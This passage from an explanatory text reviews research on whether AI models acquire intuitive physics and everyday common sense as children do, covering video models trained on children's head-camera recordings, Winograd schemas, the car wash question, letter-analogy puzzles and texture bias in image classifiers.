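For the language model, he assumes 3 × 10¹³ tokens (the short pieces into which a program cuts text) of 3 bytes each, which makes 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes. The child is slightly ahead. (LeCun adds that a person would need 450,000 years to read all that text. This counts every token as a whole word. With his own figure of 2 × 10¹³ words, it would take about 300,000 years.)

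These numbers are very rough. In the slides of an earlier talk, LeCun (2024) assumed 10 bytes per second for each fiber and 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text, which made the child's total more than 50 times larger. Since then, his estimate for the nerve has fallen tenfold, and the amount of text has grown by a factor of 4.5. When he repeated the argument at a conference in Paris, reported by The Next Web in *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, the two amounts were about equal. Because the estimate has changed so much, it supports only the claim that the two amounts are not wildly different.

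Children get far less language than language models do. Frank (2023) gives a soft upper limit of about a million words a month for the speech around a child, or 60 million words by the age of five. LeCun's language model is trained on more than 300,000 times as many.

The usual objection to LeCun's comparison is that most of what reaches the eye is redundant. By his method, an hour of looking at a bedroom ceiling delivers about 7 gigabytes, but the last fifty minutes add almost nothing to the first ten. In a Lex Fridman Podcast interview, published as *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, Fridman also suggested that language is already compressed, so a byte of text may contain much more knowledge than a byte of vision. LeCun replied that the environment is far richer than anything people can express in language.

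He has also argued, in a post that Le (2025) copied out in *Model Distillation*, that this kind of learning needs redundancy. He has a point, because pretraining works by predicting one part of the data from another, which is possible only if the parts have something in common. A perfectly compressed file looks like random noise, so a model could learn nothing by trying to predict its next byte. But this shows only that some redundancy is useful, not that bytes are a good measure of how much there is to learn.

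People born blind pose a more serious problem for the comparison. A reader of the forum post *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* commented that blind and deafblind people should be included in the same tables as everyone else. By LeCun's calculation, they would receive almost none of the 10¹⁴ bytes, yet they grow up knowing that objects persist and that other people have aims. Touch and hearing evidently supply enough information to learn this, at a much lower rate.

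The video model V-JEPA 2 trained on more than 1.7 million hours of video, over 100 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, and still did little better than chance on IntPhys 2. LeCun doesn't claim that video alone is enough. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, he says that learning from video by prediction has turned out to be much harder than learning from text. If the problem isn't the amount of video, it could be the kind of video, the way models learn from it, or something that no video contains. Researchers can test whether the kind of video matters by training models on recordings from cameras worn on children's heads.

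### Words from one child's recordings

SAYCam is the older of the two main collections. Three children, known as S, A and Y, wore a head camera for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. They recorded 472 hours of video with sound, 194 of them from S. The families had no instructions about what to do, so the recordings show toddlers' ordinary days, including long stretches of floor, blurred head turns and toys held too close to the lens.

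BabyView is newer and larger than SAYCam. The 2025 version has 868 hours of video, mostly of 34 children between about five months and three years old, recorded at home by their families. It also includes about 100 hours from older children at a preschool. One child contributed 132 hours, recorded between 9 and 30 months of age. The cameras also recorded motion data, which SAYCam lacks.

Both collections begin recording children after the age of about three and a half months, when infants show the first signs of expecting hidden objects to persist. A model trained on this video therefore gets the experience of children who already have this knowledge. A crawling one-year-old also sees different things from a baby lying on its back, so nobody yet knows how well a model would learn from what a three-month-old sees.

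The best-known study of word learning with SAYCam is *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang, Orhan and Lake, 2024). It used 61 hours of recordings from S, together with transcripts of what people said to him. The model turned each video frame and each utterance into a list of numbers. Training made the two lists more alike if the frame and the utterance had occurred together, and less alike if they came from different moments. The data did not show which word in "look at the ball" referred to which part of the picture.

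The researchers tested the model by giving it a word and four frames from the recordings, only one of which showed what the word named. It chose correctly about 62% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. With photographs of objects on plain backgrounds, which looked quite unlike S's home, it was right about 35% of the time.

This result was important in 2024 because some researchers had thought that learning words required specialized built-in knowledge. The model learned them with a general method, from about 1% of what one child saw and heard. But it started from written transcripts, so it didn't have to find the words in a stream of sound as a baby does. It learned mostly nouns, and the drop to 35% suggests that much of what it learned was tied to the particular ball and kitchen in its training data. Learning that the word "ball" goes with round things also doesn't teach a model where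 a ball goes when it rolls behind a sofa.

A yearly competition called BabyLM tests how much language a model can learn from a child-sized body of text. Entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, much of it transcribed speech and children's books. A child hears that many words in about eight years, by Frank's upper estimate. The best entries have done surprisingly well on grammar tests, and in the first round, in 2023, some beat models trained on far more text. Adding pictures has not obviously helped, since no model trained on both text and images in the second round beat the simple models that the organizers supplied for comparison.

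The third round, in 2025, limited the number of times a model could go through its text and added a track in which a small model learns from a larger one's feedback. The organizers reported that this feedback can produce good language models, and that the best entries in the text-only and feedback tracks improved on earlier years. So a model can learn grammar from as many words as a child might hear, though it usually needs to go through the text several times. Grammar is a favorable case, however, because enough sentences will reveal it, whereas people rarely state basic facts about objects, such as that a cup still exists when it is inside a cupboard.

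### A failure with SAYCam

For physics, the obvious experiment is to train V-JEPA on a child's recordings and give it the tests used on other video models. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, did this with all 472 hours of SAYCam. They used IntPhys 2, the harder set of possible and impossible videos, and compared the result with three other models:

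| Model | Training video | Score on IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | SAYCam, 472 hours | 0.50 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Mixed video, about 1.73 million hours | 0.52 |
| VideoMAE, which predicts pixels | SAYCam | 0.53 |
| V-JEPA | Instructional videos, 128 hours | 0.54 |

(Bordes and colleagues got a somewhat higher score from V-JEPA 2, so the exact figure evidently depends on the version and the settings.)

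Su and colleagues conclude that changing the amount and kind of video may not be enough, and that models may also need information about the child's movements. Their result is consistent with this but is weak evidence for it. All four scores are within the range that guessing would produce, so none of the models was clearly better than the others, and the test can't be used to compare their training data. Su and colleagues also noticed that each model's surprise followed nearly the same course in the possible and impossible versions of a video, so small random differences could decide which version had the higher average.

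IntPhys, an easier test, would be more informative here. Garrido and colleagues' model, in the last row, did well on it, so a much lower score from the SAYCam model would be evidence that children's recordings are worse training material for V-JEPA. They may well be, since a head camera moves constantly and seldom shows a complete event from a good angle.

SAYCam is also small. Its 472 hours of recordings come from three homes, and a four-year-old has been awake for more than thirty times as long. Su and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in general terms. The dataset's size seemed a stronger explanation before another group got much better results from a single child's recordings.

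### A success with BabyView

In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a different kind of model on BabyView. A zero-shot model performs a task without having seen examples of it with the right answers.

The training exercise uses pairs of frames that are between 0.15 and 0.45 seconds apart. A program cuts each frame into 1,024 small square patches. The model receives the whole first frame but only about 100 randomly chosen patches of the second, and has to fill in the rest. In symbols, if $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the two frames and $\Psi$ is the model, training reduces

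$$\lVert f_2 - \Psi(f_1, f_2^{\text{masked}}) \rVert^2$$

where $f_2^{\text{masked}}$ is the second frame with 90% of its patches missing.

The exercise is designed so that the model gets an object's appearance from the first frame and its movement from a few patches of the second frame. A hundred scattered patches are far too few to show what a cup looks like, so the model has to take that from the first frame. But if one of the patches contains a piece of the handle, slightly to the left of where it was, the model can work out that the cup has moved left. When Aw and colleagues trained the same network with patches missing equally from both frames, it did much worse.

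Once the model is trained, the researchers use it by making a small change to its input and seeing how the output changes. To find where a point on the cup went between two frames, they paint a white dot on that point in the first frame. They run the model with and without the dot and find where the two predicted second frames differ most. The point moved to that place, because the dot moves with the cup in the model's prediction.

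They find the edges of an object in a similar way. Starting from a single picture, they take a patch from the cup, place it about 30 pixels to one side in the second frame, and let the model fill in the rest. A model that has learned that objects hold together moves the whole cup and leaves the table where it is. Whatever moved along with the patch is the object. (They also have to keep the corners of the picture fixed, or the model may respond as if the camera had moved and shift the entire scene.)

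The dot method also gives depth when it is used on two pictures taken side by side, as by two eyes, because nearer points shift more between the pictures. The BabyView model correctly identified the farther of two points more than 90% of the time.

For physics, Aw and colleagues built their own test from 100 pairs of pictures in which a hand moves something on a table. The model receives the first picture, a patch that shows where the hand ends up, and some fixed patches around the border. It then has to predict the rest of the second picture. The pairs cover five situations:

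- Part of an object moves, and the rest has to move with it.
- A support moves away, and the object on it has to fall.
- The bottom object of a stack moves, and the one on top has to go along.
- One object pushes into another, and the other has to move.
- One object moves, and another some distance away has to stay where it is.

The model trained on BabyView scored close to 100% in almost all of these. So did a version trained only on the 132 hours from one child, even when it went through them just once, in roughly the order the child experienced them. This result matters because a child's two years of experience come in a fixed order, and networks trained on material in order tend to forget what came early.

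The scoring is lenient, however. A prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the true second picture than to the first, so a model that moves the object about halfway will usually pass. Aw and colleagues also computed a finer score, which ranked the models in the same order, but the finding of near-perfect physics comes from the lenient score.

### Why both results can be right

V-JEPA 2 with its usual training scored close to 100% on most of Aw and colleagues' categories but failed IntPhys 2, where Su and colleagues measured a score of 0.52. The two tests therefore measure quite different things.

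The main difference is that a model needs memory for the hidden objects in IntPhys 2. Aw and colleagues deliberately left out object permanence, arguing that tests of it mainly measure working memory, so one can't tell whether a model that fails lacks an understanding of physics or failed to retain information. That is reasonable for a test of physics, but their model could not have taken a test of hidden objects anyway, because it receives only two frames. If a ball is already hidden behind a box in the first frame, nothing in the input shows that it was there.

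The design of the model also matters. Aw and colleagues trained a V-JEPA 2 network on the same 868 hours, and it scored far below 100% on their physics test. This is better evidence about architecture than the SAYCam result because both models trained on the same data. However, V-JEPA 2 doesn't produce pixels, so Aw and colleagues had to score it by the distance between representations, and they warn against comparing the two kinds of score directly. V-JEPA 2 did pass when trained on its usual large collection, so it seems to need more video, or more varied video, than these children provided.

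A network with no built-in notion of an object learned something very like cohesion, one of the core knowledge principles, from one child's recordings. This is a real argument that cohesion need not be innate. But the test did not cover continuity, the principle that matters most for hidden objects, so the result supports a more limited conclusion about infants than it may seem to.

The model also relied on choices made by Aw and colleagues, who picked an exercise that separates appearance from motion and wrote the small programs that place the dot or shift the patch. They describe this as a kind of innateness in which the learning machinery is built in but the content isn't, and suggest that evolution could have supplied circuits that do the same job as their programs. If so, children could be born with ways of finding out about objects instead of beliefs about them, which is close to the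 second possibility Baillargeon left open in 1987. The idea is hard to test because nobody has found such circuits.

### What the recordings leave out

A head camera records what a child sees after turning around, but not why the child turned. If a toddler drops a spoon from a high chair five times, the video shows the spoon falling, but not that she was trying something out, what she expected, or that she stopped because she had her answer. The video may also show a parent picking up the spoon and saying "all gone", but a model trained on the video can't ask the parent anything, and the parent isn't adjusting to what the model has understood.

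Aw and colleagues' model lacks even simple information about movement. When a baby turns its head, the whole view slides sideways, but the baby can easily tell this from a moving room because its brain issued the command to turn and its inner ear senses the turn. The model has neither source of information, so Aw and colleagues had to hold the corners of the picture still.

The lack of actions in the training data probably doesn't explain why the models fail with hidden objects, since babies at first learn largely by observation (LeCun, 2022). Action may matter more for what babies learn later, such as which objects are heavy and what will balance.

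Block towers are a good test of this, because children learn about balance partly by building things that fall down. Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, compared two ways of teaching a vision-language model about towers. They used Qwen3-VL-8B, a fairly small model, and simulated pictures of two to four colored cubes. In some pictures the top block was off center, and in others a block lay on the floor beside the tower. The model had one of four tasks:

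- Judge whether the tower with the displaced top block is stable.
- Give a number that moves the top block sideways to the center.
- Give a number that moves the block on the floor sideways to the center.
- Give two numbers that move the block on the floor sideways and up onto the tower.

One group of models learned by trial and error. For each picture, the model produced 16 answers, and a program scored each one on where the block would end up and whether the tower would stand. The maximum score was 20 points, or 1 for the stability judgment. Training then made answers more likely if they scored above the average of the 16 and less likely if they scored below it. The other group learned from examples of correct answers. The researchers trained each model on one task for 10,000 steps, then tested it on all four.

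Both methods worked on the task that the model had practiced. Most models reached or nearly reached the maximum, though trial and error got only 17.3 on the two-number task, where learning from examples got 19.9. Transfer to the other tasks was poor:

| Practiced task | New task | Trial and error | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center the top block | Center the floor block | −0.2 of 20 | −0.3 of 20 |
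| Center the floor block | Center the top block | 0.0 of 20 | −0.1 of 20 |
| Move the floor block onto the tower | Center the floor block | 5.4 of 20 | 19.3 of 20 |
| Center the top block | Judge stability | 0.79 of 1 | 0.62 of 1 |

The first two rows are the most striking because centering a block on the floor is the same problem as centering one on top of a tower, except that the distances are larger. A model that had learned how far to move a block, given how far off center it is, would have no difficulty. These models had evidently learned only which numbers to give for one kind of picture.

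In the third row, the model that had learned by trial and error often kept giving two numbers when the task called for one. Counting only answers in the right format raises its score to 12.8, still well below the other model's. Only the last row clearly favors trial and error, and that advantage may be a misprint, because Schulze Buschoff and colleagues give 0.62 for both methods in one passage. On 100 photographs of real wooden towers, the models trained to judge stability were right 60% of the time after trial and error and 59% after learning from examples. Guessing gives 50%, and people did better than the models.

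Schulze Buschoff and colleagues also trained probes on the models' internal representations. The probes could read off the tower's stability and the position of its top block almost perfectly, even before any of this training. The information was in the model, but the model didn't use it when it answered. (They add that a few pixels along the middle of the picture give the stability away, so the probe may have found something simpler than balance.)

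Interaction may still help, because the model in the main experiment never saw what its action did. It saw one picture, gave a number and got a score, whereas a child watches the tower lean, hears it fall and can try again with the same blocks. The researchers also made a version in which the model saw two earlier moves and their results before choosing its own. What it learned there didn't transfer either, even to the single-picture version of the same task. But someone else had chosen those earlier moves, so the model still couldn't decide what to try next.

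The models showed some signs of useful learning. An older model that had practiced centering the top block learned the stability task faster than one that hadn't, so it had picked up something the two tasks share. Another model learned two tasks in sequence by trial and error and could still do both at the end, while a model that learned from examples soon got worse at the first. All of these models were small, and training adjusted only a small set of added parameters and left the original network unchanged. Letting a larger model run its own experiments with many kinds of objects, and see the results, would come much closer to what children do.

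## Everyday questions put to language models in words

Researchers can test the everyday knowledge that language models pick up from text by asking them questions, but good questions are hard to write. Models have passed one famous test without convincing its designers that they had common sense, and they have failed simpler questions that they seemed to have the knowledge to answer.

### The trophy and the suitcase

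In 2011, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test built from pairs of sentences. The best-known pair is:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

A program has to say what "it" refers to, which is the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. Levesque called such pairs Winograd schemas, after Terry Winograd, who used one in his 1972 doctoral thesis.

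The pairing defeats most simple shortcuts. A program that always picks the nearer noun gives the same answer for both sentences and gets one wrong. The designers also tried to exclude sentences that word associations would settle, such as one about a racecar passing a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. The remaining sentences seemed to require knowing, for example, that a thing won't go into a container if the thing is too big or the container too small. People use such knowledge so easily that they may not notice a sentence is ambiguous.

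*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reviews how programs later performed on the schemas. Ernest Davis wrote most of the published schemas, and his co-authors include Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models. At the only competition, in 2016, the best of six programs got 58% on a set of pronoun questions meant as a preliminary round. Most of the others relied on facts their developers had supplied for the published examples, and they did no better than chance on new ones. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), a system first beat chance on the schemas themselves in 2018, with 57.1% accuracy. Later systems reached 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% that November, close to the human score of about 95%. The successful programs were pretrained language models trained further on similar sentences.

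The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had predicted this in an email to Davis in 2011. He expected engineers to find clever tricks for this one type of sentence without making progress on the general problem of understanding. Kocijan and colleagues think he was right, partly because some of the sentences broke the designers' own rules. In 37 of the 273 standard test sentences, a simple association is enough to find the answer. For example, if a tree crashes through a roof and "it" needs repairing, "it" is probably the roof, since people don't repair trees.

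These 37 can't explain the result, however, because a program that got all of them right would still need about 89% on the other 236 to reach 90.1% overall. Kocijan and colleagues also cite a study by Yanai Elazar and others that attributes the high scores to lax scoring, giveaways left in the questions and help that leaked in from the huge training texts. Scores dropped significantly when Elazar's group corrected for these. Models that chose the right noun also often failed to pick the right explanation for that choice.

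The designers assumed that a system able to resolve such sentences would also know a great deal more. That assumption was wrong, and Kocijan and colleagues conclude that success on the schemas doesn't demonstrate common sense. Their conclusion about the test is fair, but it doesn't show that the models of 2019 had no common sense.

### Walking to the car wash

In a newer kind of question, the answer depends on an unstated requirement. In one example that spread on social media in February 2026, someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 meters away and asks whether to walk or drive. They have to drive, because the car must be at the car wash to be washed.

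In Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, which the software company Opper published that month, 42 of the 53 models answered "walk" on the first attempt. Over ten more attempts, five models answered "drive" every time and 33 never did. Of 10,000 people who got the same two options, 71.5% chose "drive".

One of the models, Sonar, said to drive on its first attempt, arguing that walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. In the ten later attempts, it made the same argument but concluded each time that the person should walk. So a model may give the correct answer for reasons unrelated to the car.

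The best-documented test of such questions is in *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The paper points out that a model may answer "drive" because the car has to be at the car wash, or only because it favors driving as the safe choice. To tell these apart, one has to ask about a trip that doesn't require the car, such as going to the car wash to buy a gift card.

They began with seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and measured how strongly each one favored walking at a distance $d$:

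$$s(d) = \log p(\text{walk}) - \log p(\text{drive})$$

A positive score favors walking. They moved the car wash from 10 meters away to 100 kilometers in 14 steps, and did the same with a coffee shop, to which a person can walk. If a model treats the presence of the car as decisive, its score for the car wash should be negative at every distance. What they found instead was roughly

$$s_{\text{car wash}}(d) \approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d) + \delta$$

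where $\delta$ is a negative number that differs from model to model. The need for the car pushed every model toward driving, but distance still mattered much as it did for coffee. Six of the seven favored walking to a car wash 100 meters away, in all six wordings of the question. They switched to driving only somewhere between 200 meters and 3 kilometers, when the walk was getting long. The seventh gave the right answer because it barely favored walking even to a coffee shop 10 meters away.

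To see how common such failures are, Li and colleagues wrote 500 questions and asked 14 models each one ten times. On the 142 basic questions with a hidden requirement, the models were wrong 15.8% of the time on average, ranging from 6.5% for Kimi K2.5 to 29.4% for GPT-OSS-120B. They were wrong 38.5% of the time when the requirement was to bring something along, such as the car. For other requirements, such as the shop offering the service, the error rate was between 7% and 18%.

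Accuracy also depended on how the scenarios were worded. Li and colleagues wrote 19 of them in three versions, with the misleading detail strong, medium or weak. In the car wash scenario, the three versions put the car wash 50 meters from the front door, a ten-minute walk away and two miles away. Average accuracy over the 19 scenarios was 70.0% with the strong detail, 76.1% with the medium one and 84.3% with the weak one.

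Their most careful test has 100 pairs of questions that differ by a word or two. In one pair, the object is a couch in one version and a lamp in the other, and only the couch is too heavy to carry. Five people judged each version, and a pair qualified only if at least four agreed on each answer and the two answers were opposite. In July 2026, ten models answered every version seven times. The table shows how often each model chose the more cautious option, such as driving, when the requirement applied and when it didn't. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives a score of 1 for a perfect model and 0 for a model that always chooses the same option.

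| | Requirement applies | Requirement removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 12% | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 99% | 19% | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 23% | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-32B | 90% | 25% | 0.65 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87% | 24% | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
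| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| People | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

(The figures for people are flattering, since the same judgments decided which questions to keep.)

The first column shows that five of the ten models had largely overcome the failure that made the car wash question famous. They noticed hidden requirements about as often as people did, or more often. But every model made more mistakes of the opposite kind, acting on a requirement that wasn't there. Some also still had trouble when an object had to be brought along. GPT-5.4 chose correctly on only 47% of its attempts at such questions. When asked how to get across the street to have new tires put on a car, the ten models answered "drive" only 46% of the time on average. The test did not include the successors to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

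Longer reasoning helped very little. When Li and colleagues told four of the models to think step by step, the difference in the last column changed by at most about 0.01. They also asked the models to list the necessary conditions or to break the goal into steps. Only one of the twelve combinations of model and instruction produced a reliable improvement, a small one of 0.04.

Two other studies report high scores on the car wash question when the model is made to state the task before answering. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, raised Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0% to 85% this way. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Sonnet 4.6 scored 100% with the same method alone, but 0% and 30% when the instructions were part of two longer prompts. Both studies used only the original question, for which driving is always right, so an instruction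 that merely made the model favor driving would have scored just as well.

The original question is also becoming less useful as a test. In a later poll by Opper, the web-searching model Sonar Pro answered it correctly and mentioned the car wash test in its explanation.

Older models, at least, show similar gaps on stories about people. *INTUIT*, by Prunty, O'Flynn and colleagues, compared 147 people with four OpenAI models on short stories written in closely matched versions. In one version, for example, somebody drops a glass ornament, and in another they put it down gently. GPT-4o was only about three points behind people on questions that needed a single inference. But all four models fell further behind when a question depended on what an object is for or what somebody intends, which a driver has to judge when a child's ball rolls into the road. The models did relatively well on questions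 about feelings.

### Letter puzzles for children and models

The car wash question is about familiar things. *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people and models could apply a familiar idea to unfamiliar material. Melanie Mitchell, who has studied analogies in people and machines since the 1990s, co-wrote the paper. The researchers gave letter puzzles to 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four language models available in 2024.

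In a simple puzzle, `a b` changes to `a c`, and the solver has to say what `g h` changes to. Most people say `g i`, moving the last letter one place forward in the alphabet. Other puzzles involve doubling letters, skipping one or going backward. In the hardest, `c d` changes to `b d`, and `m m n n` should then become `l l n n`.

Everyone did five puzzles with the ordinary alphabet, five with the Greek one and five with an invented alphabet of keyboard symbols. They received each alphabet in order beforehand. In the symbol alphabet, `* @` changes to `* %`, so `~ $` should change to `~ {`, because `{` comes after `$` in the list. To make the comparison with groups of people fairer, each model took the test more than 50 times with slightly different letters.

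| | Ordinary alphabet | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

The children did about as well with unfamiliar alphabets as with ordinary letters, but every model did worse. GPT-4o scored 23 points higher than the children with ordinary letters and 19 points lower with symbols.

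To find the cause, Stevenson and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 directly which symbol comes before or after another. It did about equally well in all three alphabets, so something else must have caused its trouble with the puzzles. When they tested one rule at a time, the models could double a symbol in any alphabet, which doesn't require knowing the order. Going backward or skipping a symbol was much harder. Stevenson and colleagues suggest that the models lack a flexible idea of an alphabet as an ordered list that they could apply to a new alphabet.

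The scoring accounts for some of the gap. Replacing the last letter with `c` gives another answer to the first puzzle, `g c`. This follows a valid rule, but people never answered this way, and Stevenson and colleagues counted it as wrong. Counting such answers as right would raise GPT-4o's score from 65% to 78% over all three alphabets, above the children's 66%. The models also had to answer within ten tokens, so they couldn't work through the list in writing. But they got a worked example that the people didn't, and the researchers used the wording of the question that suited the models best.

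Mitchell and Martha Lewis had earlier found a similar weakness, using puzzles with shuffled alphabets. Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that such puzzles require counting positions in a list, which language models are bad at. When they let GPT-4 write and run small programs, which it used mainly to find the positions of letters, it did about as well as people.

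This is good evidence that GPT-4 could find the rule once it had the positions. But Webb and colleagues also let GPT-4 reason at length when it had the programs, while without them it had to give only the answer, so the extra reasoning may have produced some of the improvement. Their explanation also doesn't fit Claude 3.5 very well, since it could find neighboring symbols and still did badly on the symbol puzzles.

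The children's study appeared in a journal in January 2026, according to a University of Amsterdam press release that describes its four models as among today's leading ones. The models were already old by then. Newer work covers only parts of the question. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) again found, in another Llama 3.1 model, that accuracy falls as the alphabet gets further from its usual order. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports that two small models solved most next-letter puzzles after two examples, though puzzles that went backward remained harder. Neither study compared current leading models with children. The 2024 scores therefore can't show whether such a gap still exists, and a repeat of the study should let the models reason before they answer.

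### What the errors are evidence of

Davis, Marcus and Mitchell take errors like these as a sign that something is missing. A person who understands why the car has to be at the car wash will give the same answer when the distance is shorter, and a child who understands what an alphabet is can use a new one. Kocijan and colleagues still regard common sense as a major unsolved problem in AI. Stevenson and colleagues say their results add to the growing evidence against the view that these models reason.

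People get trick questions wrong too, so it would be unfair to expect models to be perfect. But human error doesn't explain why nine of the ten models in Li and colleagues' study were worse than the human raters at telling when a requirement applied. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the raters. More than a quarter of people got the car wash question wrong, but that was in a quick survey with two buttons, and most of them would presumably notice the mistake when they arrived without a car. The raters in Li and colleagues' study, who had training and instructions, did far better on similar questions.

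A deeper reply uses the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, what someone is able to do in principle, and performance, what they do on a particular occasion. A student who knows the material may fail an exam because of anxiety, and one who doesn't know it may pass by cheating. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) complain that researchers almost always use the distinction to discount a model's successes and rarely to excuse its failures.

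Some failures should be excused because they come more from how a model receives text than from how it reasons. Language models became notorious for miscounting the letters in "strawberry", but *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) explains that a model may receive the word as three pieces, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", with no direct access to the letters.

It is less clear whether the car wash errors occur because models fail to apply knowledge they have. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) argue that they do in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*. They gave 12 models 1,145 questions that invite calculation but assume something impossible, such as lighting a cigarette lighter 50 meters under water. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time, and eight of the 12 did so less than 30% of the time. Wu and colleagues selected questions that had already made a model fail, so these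 rates are a poor guide to everyday use. Models that had failed could often supply the relevant fact when asked about it without the distracting task.

Their evidence covers only some of the failures. They followed up on cases in which a model had already noticed the problem and gone along with the request anyway, so it is no surprise that the model had the knowledge. These cases made up 13.5% of all Claude Opus 4.7's answers. In another 31.1%, it carried out the task without mentioning the problem, and in those cases it might lack the knowledge.

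The distinction may also not suit language models well. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) points out that people's trouble with complicated sentences grows with the load on their memory, and argues that more time or memory would not change how language models handle them. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) proposes keeping the distinction by looking for a model's competence in the probabilities it gives to words instead of in its replies to questions. Li and colleagues measured these probabilities in their seven open models and found the effect of distance there too, so at least in those models the error wasn't only a matter of how they phrased their answers. But the models couldn't reason before choosing a word, and a person might also think "walk" before remembering the car.

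Errors have generally shrunk with each generation of models, most clearly on Winograd schemas. On Wu and colleagues' questions, Claude Opus's score rose from 44.5% to 54.8% between versions 4.6 and 4.7, and GPT's from 41.2% to 45.5% between 5.4 and 5.5. But progress is uneven. In Wunderlich's ten attempts, GPT-5 was right seven times, while the later GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were never right. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) reports that on Lewis and Mitchell's puzzles, GPT-3 scored 48.8%, GPT-4 45.2% and people 75.3%.

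These results don't completely fit either side. The models nearly always detect a hidden requirement and can often state the relevant fact when asked, so "missing understanding" is too broad a description. But most of them still don't base their answers on that fact as consistently as people do. The two-year-olds who searched for a ball below a solid shelf may have had a similar problem.

Critics also need to say what would change their minds, because they can dismiss any single passed test as the result of tricks. Fresh pairs of questions would be a reasonable standard, since a model can't do well on them by always giving the cautious answer. If a model matched people on new pairs across many subjects, including those where an object has to be brought along, it would be much harder to argue that the model lacked this part of common sense.

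## Pictures that contradict what a model expects

A model that tells someone to walk to the car wash fails to use a fact it has learned. Models that answer questions about pictures often make the opposite mistake and answer with what is usually true instead of what the picture shows. Ordinary photographs hide this mistake because what is usually true is also true in the photograph, so researchers make pictures where it isn't.

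### A cat in elephant skin

An image classifier is a network that takes a picture and assigns a probability to each label on a fixed list. In the 2010s, many researchers thought that such networks recognized a car roughly as people do, by combining edges into parts such as wheels, and parts into the shape of a car. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether the networks instead relied on texture, meaning surface patterns such as fur or skin.

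They made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The best known shows the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant. People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and then clicked on one of 16 kinds of object. The instructions told them that there was no right or wrong answer. Four networks classified the same pictures. The score ignores answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture:

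$$\text{shape score} = \frac{\text{shape answers}}{\text{shape answers} + \text{texture answers}}$$

People scored 95.9%. ResNet-50, a standard network at the time, scored 22.1%, and the other three scored between 17% and 43%.

All four networks had trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labeled photographs whose subjects can often be identified by texture alone. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to contain an object's outline. It still had the right label, out of 1,000, among its first five guesses for 70% of the photographs. They then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which kept the outlines but made texture useless for identifying objects. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures had a shape score of 81%. The network's design had not changed, so its earlier preference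 for texture must have come from the training pictures.

Children rely on shape when they learn the names of objects. In a 1988 experiment by Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones, young children heard a made-up name for a small object and then used the name for other things of the same shape, even if the size or texture was very different. The habit gets stronger as children learn more nouns, so it is probably at least partly learned too.

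Larger models have since moved most of the way toward the human pattern. In 2023, Google researchers reported a shape score of 87% for ViT-22B, an image model with 22 billion adjustable numbers. It was also trained on about four billion pictures, so we can't tell how much of the change came from its size. The difference between human and machine vision, which looked basic in 2018, turned out to depend largely on training.

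### X-rays that gave away the hospital

Going by texture usually works, because almost everything with elephant skin is an elephant. Other shortcuts depend on an accident of how somebody collected the data, and these can fail badly in a new place. The best-known medical case is a 2018 study by John Zech and colleagues of networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The X-rays came from three American sources with very different rates of the disease:

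| Source | X-rays | With pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai Hospital, New York | 42,396 | 34.2% |
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 112,120 | 1.2% |
| Indiana University's hospital network | 3,807 | 1.0% |

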